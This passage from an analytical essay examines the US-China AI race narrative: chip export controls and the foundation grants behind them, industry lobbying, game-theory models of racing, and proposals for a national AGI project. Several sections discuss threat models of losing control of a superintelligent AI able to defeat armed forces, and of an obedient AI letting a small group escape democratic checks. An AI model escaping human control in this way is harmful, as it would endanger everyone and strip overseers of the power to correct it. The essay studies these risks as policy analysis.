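Anthropic's first premise is the one Sam Altman gave Elon Musk for starting OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders made their own version of the argument after working for Altman. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is one reason he supports export controls. But a Chinese developer who distrusts the United States could also argue that the United States must not build it first.

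A company can still use the argument correctly without being the most careful in the world, as long as it is careful enough to do more good than harm by taking part. In principle several companies could meet that test at once, but it gets harder with each one that joins. Suppose the first careful company cuts the risk by 2 points through its research and example and adds 1 point by intensifying the competition, for a net reduction of 1 point. A second, equally careful company has less left to improve, so it might cut the risk by only half a point while adding another full point. It would then raise the risk by half a point overall, even though its founders have the same intentions as the first company's and make the same argument.

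Some outside measure is therefore needed to tell good uses of the argument from bad ones. The Future of Life Institute's grades are a start, and by them Anthropic has a much better claim than Musk's xAI, which received an F. But the institute relies on public data and what companies choose to tell it, and it grades how companies handle their own risks without estimating how much they speed up their rivals.

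## Who has used the race with China in Washington, and for what?

Amodei's warning that authoritarian states must not build AI first is also advice about American policy. In Washington, people with ties to AI safety funders have used the race with China to argue for limits on chip exports. Technology companies and their investors have used it to argue against safety rules and for military contracts and looser copyright law.

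*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the argument spread. Liu presented its findings in an article for Transformer, which Hashim edits. The article puts newspaper advertisements, testimony, essays and submissions to government next to the policies each speaker wanted and the money each stood to make. This shows who used the argument and who could profit from it, but not that it changed any official's decision. The article also doesn't count lobbying that left China out, so we can't tell what share of lobbying relied on the argument.

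Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that works on catastrophic risks, funded much of the policy work the article describes. Transformer disclosed that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder and supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The article names Open Philanthropy among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, but a reader might still suspect it of going easy on the foundation.

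### Grants, reports and jobs

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes how the policy came about. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, said that two institutions outside the administration, CSET and the National Security Commission on AI, had the most influence on the policy. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt chaired it.

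Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a $55 million grant to launch CSET. Two more grants in 2021 brought the centre's total funding to over $100 million, according to CSET. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists the larger of the two.

| Date | Open Philanthropy grant | American chip policy |
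|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million to launch CSET | First Trump administration restricts sales to Huawei later that year |
| January 2021 | $8 million to CSET | Incoming Biden officials have instructions to start on equipment controls |
| August 2021 | $38.9 million to CSET | Several former CSET staff are working in the administration |
| January 2022 | $2.9 million for technology policy fellowships | Biden has approved the controls by early 2022 |
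| October 2022 | | Administration publishes the controls |
| April 2023 | $5.5 million to RAND | |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million to RAND | Administration tightens the controls |

CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, a former intelligence official who had also researched existential risk at Oxford and sat on Schmidt's commission. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. The commission's 2021 report also recommended export controls. By then Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and the commission's research lead, Chris McGuire, had all joined the Biden administration. With the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they and their colleagues turned these proposals into policy. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect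 of the policy.

These grants, reports and jobs are well documented. Some critics draw a much less certain conclusion from them, that a foundation worried about AI catastrophe brought about the controls because it feared China would win a race to AGI.

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for its first grant hardly fit. It thought national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, and warned that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse". It listed arms-race dynamics among those risks. It also worried that CSET might prompt regulation too early, but didn't mention export controls.

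The American government had also begun restricting Chinese technology before CSET could have had much influence. The first Trump administration restricted Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it used an obscure rule to stop foreign factories that relied on American technology from supplying the company. The administration put China's leading chipmaker on a blacklist and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its best equipment. McGuire said these steps had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools".

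The timing also weakens the inference. Transformer says that fear of AGI partly drove the Biden administration's policy, but also that key officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, a month after the first controls. The officials who spoke to The Wire China described a broader worry about losing the lead in a technology important to national security, and said that China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 had made them want to act sooner. Fear of AGI therefore explains the later rounds of controls better than the first.

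On the other hand, Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million in August 2021, after several CSET scholars had called for chip controls and moved into government. The foundation could have stopped funding this work if it had objected to it. Most likely, the United States would have restricted some chip technology anyway, and CSET's research made the restrictions more thorough and aimed them more precisely at AI. CSET could do this research largely because of Open Philanthropy's money.

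The grants to RAND came too late to affect the first controls. Matheny became RAND's president after leaving the White House, and Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend the money. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists the foundation's confidence in his past work as a reason for the first grant. He used that grant for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. He divided the second among several projects, including a new centre for China studies, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. These grants could have influenced later policy, but the records don't include the researchers' recommendations.

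In January 2022 Open Philanthropy also funded fellowships for people to work on AI or biosecurity policy at host organisations. It then became the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department and think tanks such as RAND. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes the aim as bridging the gap between policy and technology. Such a programme gives a foundation's field more influence in Washington, but connecting it with the race narrative would require evidence of what the fellows advised.

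A shared funder is weak evidence of shared opinions. The foundation that supported the people who designed the controls also supports Transformer, which criticised the thinking behind them. Helen Toner, who moved from Open Philanthropy to CSET, has argued that a "groundless sense of anxiety" about Chinese AI should not determine American regulation, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, similarly worried in Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* that people would overrate competition by default. He contrasted a "competition" frame with a "caution" frame and noted that people using one often consider the other side's actions harmful.

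### Amodei's version

Amodei has argued for controls more openly than any of these officials. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI could pose very grave threats to national security within two to three years. He also said that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a RAND draft. Under this strategy, a group of democracies would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. According to Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries could then share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or else face a superior military equipped with AI. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei argued in an essay on export controls that DeepSeek's success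 made them more important.

The entente strategy differs from the usual race narrative because the winners intend to share the prize. But Chinese leaders would have to give up their system of government to get a share, so for them the strategy makes coming second much worse. In the earlier example, China would hold back even if it were certain that the United States was racing, as long as it valued being left behind at more than 2. A leadership that expects to lose power if it comes second would value that outcome at far less than 2.

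The controls also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so Amodei has a commercial reason to support them, though he may well hold his view for the reasons he gives. Open Philanthropy has links to the leading companies too. It gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

### Can chip controls make AI safer?

The main safety argument for controls is that they give American developers more time. If China can't catch up quickly, those developers can test their models longer without losing their lead, and they might accept stricter rules.

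We can use Abraham and colleagues' model of the race to see when this would work. In the earlier example, the prizes were 10 and 2 and the cost was 1. Accelerating alone gained a country 2, twice the cost, so both countries accelerated.

Now suppose that controls leave China short of chips, so that the United States would finish first 80% of the time if both countries were careful and 90% of the time if it alone accelerated. Accelerating would gain the United States only 0.8, so it would do better to be careful as long as China was careful too. But if China could raise its own chance from 20% to 40% by accelerating, it would gain 1.6, so it would accelerate, and the United States would then accelerate as well. The controls therefore help only if they also limit how much China can gain by accelerating, which a shortage of chips might do.

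Even then, OpenAI could have a lead over China and still fall behind Anthropic if it slowed down. American companies are usually only a few months apart, and the controls leave all of them in the race. For the extra time to improve safety, the government would have to impose rules on its own companies, or the companies would have to agree to slow down.

The controls could also reduce the number of racers, which usually lowers the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the first CSET grant and later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, made two related proposals that don't depend on the premise that America is racing China. Speaking for himself, he suggested controlling exports of frontier models to any country to limit the spread of the riskiest ones, as Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety*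 (2023) reports. He also wanted security features built into advanced chips.

It is unclear how much time the controls have gained, because companies kept finding ways around them. The 2022 rules covered chips that passed a threshold for processing power and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with two slower models for the Chinese market, the A800 at 400 gigabytes a second and the H800 at 300, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The administration restricted both a year later, when it dropped the data-speed criterion and lowered the threshold for processing power by two thirds.

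China also made progress on its own chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone whose processor was more advanced than the rules were meant to let Chinese factories make. The chipmaker had used older equipment and built up the pattern in several exposures. In 2024 the administration added limits on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it working. Meanwhile, smugglers were handling orders worth more than $100 million each. The controls made chips more expensive and harder to get for Chinese companies, but a year-long gap in them meant that they delayed China less than their designers intended.

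Critics of the controls mainly object that they signal to Beijing that the race is real. Three weeks before the rules came out, Sullivan said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as chips, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". One observer called the controls "an act of war". In the assurance game, a Chinese official who had doubted that the United States was racing would have had good reason after October 2022 to think it more likely.

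Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which tougher American measures corner China and make it look for leverage, possibly including in the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review warns that zero-sum thinking, which it says has taken hold among policymakers and most think tanks in Washington, raises the risk of conflict over Taiwan. China's push for domestic chips and its limits on mineral exports support the claim that each side's measures provoke the other. But they don't show that American controls provoked a Chinese race to AGI, and there is still no good evidence of such a race.

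Defenders of the controls could reply that they were meant to be narrow. Biden told his staff to "use a scalpel", and Sullivan spoke of "a small yard" with "a high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. But Biden also told his staff to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China, according to four people who knew of his instructions. That instruction was private, but Chinese officials could hear Sullivan's speech. A government that wanted only to slow the spread of dangerous models could have announced the same chip limits without talking about the size of its lead, although Chinese officials might not have believed that this was its only aim.

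### Have safety nonprofits cashed in?

The grants above don't support the harsher accusation that safety nonprofits talk about the race to raise money. Open Philanthropy gave CSET its first $55 million partly because it wanted policymakers to worry more about accidents and arms races.

The clearest examples of safety groups using race language come from lobbying. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety gave the Trump administration proposals on nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness, which it said would protect "U.S. leadership and global stability". The centre wanted stronger export controls and technology to verify the location of advanced chips. Its proposals drew on *Superintelligence Strategy*, which its founder, Dan Hendrycks, had written with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang had bought a full-page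 advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

Some people in the AI safety community had already objected to the centre's language. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* criticised its newsletter of 15 August 2023, arguing that some ways of discussing this competition hide certain truths, emphasise others and support a mindset of conflict. In 2025 the centre was asking for policies, not donations, and it may have chosen words it thought a Republican administration would accept. But these words also helped make American leadership the standard for judging AI policy.

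There are better-documented cases of individuals and companies making money this way. Anthropic's 2023 fundraising deck is one, though it described a race between companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake" in the contest with China. He soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

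### What the companies wanted

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about a scandal over Facebook users' data. The scandal had little to do with China or AI, but he warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors with different rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites his prepared notes, which called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

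The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that industry had been using the supposed arms race to argue against regulation since the mid-2010s. The race was one of the main arguments against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a broad AI accountability bill, none of which was mainly about catastrophic risk. The institute says firms have since moved from resisting rules to seeking subsidies, investment and other government support. In its view, the race makes the largest firms seem too strategically important to fail.

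Military suppliers had a more direct interest. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and said whichever country brought AI into war-fighting fastest "wins". Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said either America would own AI or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The Pentagon might have bought much of this anyway, since armed forces were already adopting AI.

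Opponents of California's SB 1047 also used the China argument in 2024. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to contact their representatives because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". But Responsible Statecraft notes that the bill's opponents also made ordinary economic arguments about innovation. The governor's veto therefore isn't good evidence that talk of China defeated the bill.

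Meta has spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, according to Responsible Statecraft. The advocacy group ran advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Its chief executive later argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

In March 2025 the leading companies told the White House what they wanted from its AI Action Plan. Three of the submissions show how the same rival could support different requests:

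| Company | What it wrote about the race | Some of its requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Voluntary partnership with the federal government; relief from state rules; freedom to train on copyrighted work |
| Google | Policy decisions will settle a "global AI competition" | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
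| Anthropic | China is trying to build "powerful dual-use AI systems" | Government capacity to test powerful models; more energy; fewer barriers to deploying AI |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. Some of the links are plausible, since data centres affect how fast American companies can train models. The link to copyright is weaker. OpenAI argued that letting AI developers use copyrighted material was a matter of national security, but this policy would also save the company from paying authors and publishers. OpenAI had used this kind of argument before. In 2017 it told officials about a Chinese AGI project, for which it never produced evidence.

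Anthropic's submission doesn't fit neatly into either group. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess dangerous models, which is a safety measure, but also wanted to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". It warned that American developers might have to move overseas if they couldn't get enough energy. Abiri puts Anthropic among the companies using national security against regulation. Some of the submission's language fits that description, but Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 later the same year.

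In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

### Does talk of China win votes?

Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who start a conversation in favour of regulating AI change their minds when he mentions China, and then say that "we need to beat the Chinese". Hashim drew a more cautious inference, telling Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists keep using the argument because they see it working.

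These opinions come from people with a side in the debate, and lobbyists can be wrong about what works. In the experiment with state legislators, messages about competition with China attracted no more engagement than messages about ethics. But Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, did give the race as his reason when he said his party wouldn't support meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to preserve American dominance.

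Warnings about losing the race to China have had mixed results in Congress and California. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race, but the moratorium didn't become law. California then passed SB 53 despite the same warnings about state rules.

People who said they wanted America to beat China also recommended opposite policies on chip exports. Nvidia called the chip controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. In August 2025 the Trump administration lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China in the White House during Trump's first term and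 under Biden, said that this removed China's biggest constraint in the AI race.

### Would safety rules lose the race?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the companies' argument that a country should give up safety oversight now in exchange for a lead that will make it secure later. He accepts that AI is a national security problem and tests the argument on its own terms. The argument holds only if a lead will last, regulation slows companies down a great deal, and racing without rules makes the country safer.

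He argues against the first by pointing out that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A gap that closes this fast suggests that a few months' advantage won't last, though benchmarks can miss differences in what models do in practice. This is a problem for safety advocates too, because the controls may gain little time if knowledge about AI spreads within months. The controls could still work better than secrecy, since a rival can copy an idea much more easily than a chip factory.

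Whether the second assumption holds depends on the kind of rule. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead, and a law makes them test each new model for two months before release. If they can work on the next model during the tests, each model comes out two months later than it would have, but the delays don't add up. The lead falls to six months and stays there. If a law instead slows all their research by 10%, they lose 1.2 months a year to a rival moving at the old pace, and the lead lasts more than six years. A law that halved their speed would end the lead in sixteen months.

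Lobbyists tend to speak as if every rule were of the last kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules is so small that even its direction is uncertain. Abiri goes further, saying that well-designed rules often help innovation, but much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. We may not be able to learn much about rules for testing AI models from rules that made carmakers build cleaner engines.

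On the third assumption, Abiri argues that deregulation would leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons later, and finally AGI that nobody can control. An adversary can use or steal a dangerous American model, so building it first offers little protection. This is his strongest point, and it doesn't depend on whether China is racing.

Abiri also says a similar logic operates in China, and notes that Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI. But the rules still required security assessments and adherence to "core socialist values". Beijing may have relaxed the rules to help its companies commercially, as many governments do, without wanting to beat the United States to AGI.

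### Who supplied the argument?

The dates don't support a strong version of some critics' claim that safety advocates, by warning that China might win the race, gave industry the argument it now uses against safety rules. Zuckerberg testified nine months before Open Philanthropy launched CSET and five years before Amodei warned the Senate against a pause. If AI Now is right about the mid-2010s, industry was using the argument even before China published its 2017 plan. Companies also had many other reasons to oppose regulation, and competition with China was a convenient argument to use.

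Safety advocates did make the argument more serious. Zuckerberg had described China as a commercial competitor that might sell better facial recognition, while Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's essays warned that it might use AI to dominate the world. People who believed this could treat a delay of a few months as a threat to national survival, and the warning was harder to dismiss as a sales pitch when it came from people who also warned about the dangers of AI. Schmidt's commission, whose only notable connection with the safety movement was Matheny, gave the argument official authority in 2021 by warning that the United States would probably lose its lead within a decade unless it acted.

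Industry's recent success has depended less on the safety advocates' version of the race argument. Sacks and Krishnan used the race to argue for faster deployment and fewer rules, although Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Their argument, much like Zuckerberg's, depends only on there being a rival who might sell more AI.

The race narrative helped safety advocates argue for chip controls, which hinder China, but it doesn't support making American companies test their models, even if the extra time that the controls were meant to provide is useless without testing. Advocates who had told Washington that the United States must stay ahead of China then had to explain why it could safely slow down. Amodei's warning that an American pause would hand power to adversaries is close to the argument against SB 1047 on Andreessen Horowitz's website, and a legislator who accepted the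 warning had little reason to reject the argument.

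## Is there a sound safety case for a national AI project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to show that beating China and slowing down for safety could be part of the same plan. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He argued that the United States would need a government project to build superintelligence, partly because only a country far ahead of its rivals could stop to make its AI safe without being overtaken.

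### A lead to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner thought AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and expected AI systems to take over AI research and produce superintelligence soon after. This part of his argument looks stronger now than it did in 2024, because METR found that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the essays, he compared the military value of superintelligence to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. In a hundred-hour ground war, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000–50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that if superintelligence compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The leading country might even be able to destroy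 a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them.

He conceded that China had not yet mobilised, but expected it to do so once its leaders took AGI seriously. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He estimated that China's best AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms or the finished models.

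The safety argument depends on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner thought developers might have to stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of their computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still lead by eighteen, but one only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably carry on.

He argued in *IV. The Project* that only a government project could get and keep such a lead. Private companies can't keep out a determined intelligence service, and he didn't want a chief executive in sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. American companies are also racing one another, so any company that used the country's lead over China to work on safety would fall behind the others. He imagined a joint venture of laboratories, cloud companies and the state, with key officials confirmed by the Senate.

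The best part of the safety case is that merging the American competitors would let them slow down together, which chip controls can't do.

Aschenbrenner called his main claim a prediction, not a recommendation. He expected the government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028 whatever anyone advised, and he wasn't confident that it would do this well.

He also had money at stake. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays. He disclosed the firm in his biography for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). If Congress spent trillions on chips and power, as he predicted, the fund's investments would probably gain. This is a good reason to check his claims about urgency carefully, but it doesn't make any of them false, since someone who sincerely expected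 AGI by 2027 might have made the same investments.

### Other arguments for going fast

Dario Amodei's October 2024 entente strategy has a similar structure but doesn't require a government project. He wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up quickly and gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies stay as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

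This is mainly an argument for protecting democracy. Amodei worried that authoritarian governments would use AI for conquest and repression, and in this passage he didn't explain how scaling quickly would help anyone keep control of the AI. Even if he is right, a safety case also needs Aschenbrenner's claim about slowing down, or something like it.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps gave a different reason for moving quickly in the 2025 Perry World House collection. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. The early nuclear age was similar, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open path to AGI would shorten this period. AGI could then help governments predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

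Kreps's argument doesn't support a secret project. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and computing use, and wants them to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a "secret weapon for whoever gets there first". A classified programme would remove the openness that is supposed to make speed safe. Her estimate that AGI was 15 to 30 years away also looks much too long after the progress of 2026. If the uncertain period will already be short, there is less to gain from shortening it, and going faster still leaves less time for safety research.

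Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, took the opposite view in the same collection. He considered speed itself dangerous because companies in a hurry were already cutting corners. Two years earlier they had sometimes held back finished models for months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks.

### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission called for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which would put the project's orders ahead of almost everyone else's. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

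Aschenbrenner wanted the country to have a lead so that it could slow down when necessary. The recommendation does not have that purpose. It sets no safety conditions and doesn't mention testing, pausing or control.

The US-China commission's proposal came five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, but this doesn't mean the essays caused it. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure such an effort, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner popularized it. Sam Altman had proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk in 2015. In an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Commissioner Michael Kuiken said he had put the idea to his colleagues, but he doesn't say in the published excerpt where he got it.

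The journalist Garrison Lovely read the report the day it came out, looking for evidence about China. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had just told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely wrote that the 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommended that the United States race to build it. He found nothing in the report to support Helberg's claim, so he concluded that the commissioners had given no grounds for it, though he didn't conclude that China wasn't racing.

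The report did describe China's ambition to lead in AI and called the two countries "neck and neck" in critical technologies generally, as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* notes. But Lovely pointed out that China's 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth about $190 billion in today's money by 2030. One market forecast put the industry at $155 billion that year. A government expecting AGI to transform its economy would presumably have set a much higher target.

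Lovely also found technical mistakes. The report referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as "a closed model". Its definition of AGI required systems to be at least as good as people and also to surpass the best of them. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the report, though they don't make its recommendation wrong.

The commissioners may have had better evidence in private, since they received classified briefings and the report has a classified annex. But Kuiken's account makes this seem less likely. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead.

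Intelligence agencies do miss things, as the Americans did with the first Soviet bomb. But on Kuiken's reasoning, no evidence of Chinese inaction could count against a sprint. General Groves reasoned the same way about Germany in 1944. The possibility of a surprise is a good reason to watch China more closely and prepare plans, which would cost far less than a sprint and provoke less reaction.

When asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He agreed that there were risks "along the way" that the country would have to confront. His answer would make sense if each government could control the AGI it built, but he was asked what would happen if neither could.

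### What Washington did instead

The government has since adopted the language more than the plan. In July 2025 the Trump administration declared that the United States was in a race, but its action plan relied on private companies. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The programme gives the Energy Department's laboratories AI and computing power for scientific research, and does not aim to build AGI before China.

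Meanwhile, the administration has allowed sales of powerful chips to China, the reverse of the lockdown Aschenbrenner expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review updated in August 2026, Dubach found Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than his political forecasts, most of which had not come true or had gone into reverse. Aschenbrenner's deadline of 2027 or 2028 for a government project hasn't passed, but the threat from China has not yet had the effect on Washington that he thought inevitable.

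### Would a project produce a lead?

A project is supposed to widen the American lead, but China's reaction could shrink it. Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence in five years without a project and in three with one. China would take seven years at its present pace and four if it mobilised. These numbers are invented, but they show what the argument depends on:

| | China does not mobilise | China mobilises |
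|---|---|---|
| No American project | American lead of 2 years | China leads by 1 year |
| American project | American lead of 4 years | American lead of 1 year |

In the case Aschenbrenner had in mind, China mobilises whatever the United States does, and the project turns a one-year deficit into a one-year lead. If China would mobilise only in response, the project cuts a two-year lead to one year, and superintelligence arrives two years sooner. The Americans would then have less time for safety research before the critical moment and could pause for less time when it came.

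The project produces the comfortable four-year lead only if China sees a wartime effort in the United States and does not respond. A secret project might avoid a response for a while, as the Manhattan Project did with Germany, but publicly recommending the project to Congress has already removed most of that advantage.

The safety case depends on a prediction about Chinese leaders, who have not clearly started a race so far. Aschenbrenner could reply that growing revenues and better models will alarm Beijing sooner or later, with or without an American project. He may be right, but the later China mobilises, the longer the United States can keep its present lead without sprinting.

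### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* a month after the Commission's report. They granted the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They then argued that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war. If the United States is about to gain the power to disarm China, China has a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. It might use cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

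Katzke and Futerman see three ways the Americans could avoid a Chinese attack, each with a problem. If China didn't understand what was at stake, it wouldn't be racing. Secrecy wouldn't work because the project would need too much electricity and too many chips and researchers to hide. If China held back because it expected to win, the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the work, the Americans lose their lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

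The first of these replies is too quick, because Aschenbrenner claimed only that China would start racing later, not that it was already racing in 2024. A country could sensibly start before its rival does. But it would have to finish before the rival noticed, and he expected the signs of approaching AGI to be obvious to everyone.

The second danger is loss of control. A country gains a decisive advantage only if its AI improves too quickly for anyone else to catch up, and that speed leaves engineers the least time to develop and test ways of controlling it. Losing control of such a system could also do the most damage, because it would be able to defeat the world's armed forces.

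Finally, the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their own country. They could ignore courts and elections, and the public would have little chance to stop a project built quickly and in secret. Aschenbrenner trusted the constitution and the habits of the armed forces to prevent this, since American generals could already seize power and don't. But generals need thousands of people to obey them, and an obedient AI would remove that check. Amodei has since argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, as The Decoder reported in 2026. That rule would protect people only if someone could enforce it against the people controlling the AI.

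Katzke and Futerman concluded that both countries should prefer restraint. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Holding back is the better choice unless a country thinks its rival is more than 8/9 (about 89%) likely to race. In the earlier assurance game, the threshold was only 1/3. If the payoffs are anything like this, governments wouldn't need perfect inspections to trust an agreement.

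But the dispute is about the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman admitted that a rational government might still build superintelligence if it thought the chance of losing control was 10% and the chance that China would otherwise build it first was 20%. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" for a related reason. He argued that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, cheating on a treaty could give a country that lead.

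Someone could also escape the trap by rejecting its first assumption. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argued that AGI won't make a nuclear first strike reliable, because nobody could rehearse such an attack and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, China has less reason to attack an American project, but the United States also has much less reason to start one, since it could still deter its enemies if it came second.

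### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark replied to Amodei within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He called the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thought developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so a coalition that scaled quickly would almost certainly get AGI before it knew how to control it. He also argued that such a coalition would virtually guarantee that China did the same.

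He proposed that each country set safety standards for its own AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and make full use of controllable "tool AI". AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines do. Each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, because an uncontrollable AI would endanger the country that built it, and a treaty could come later.

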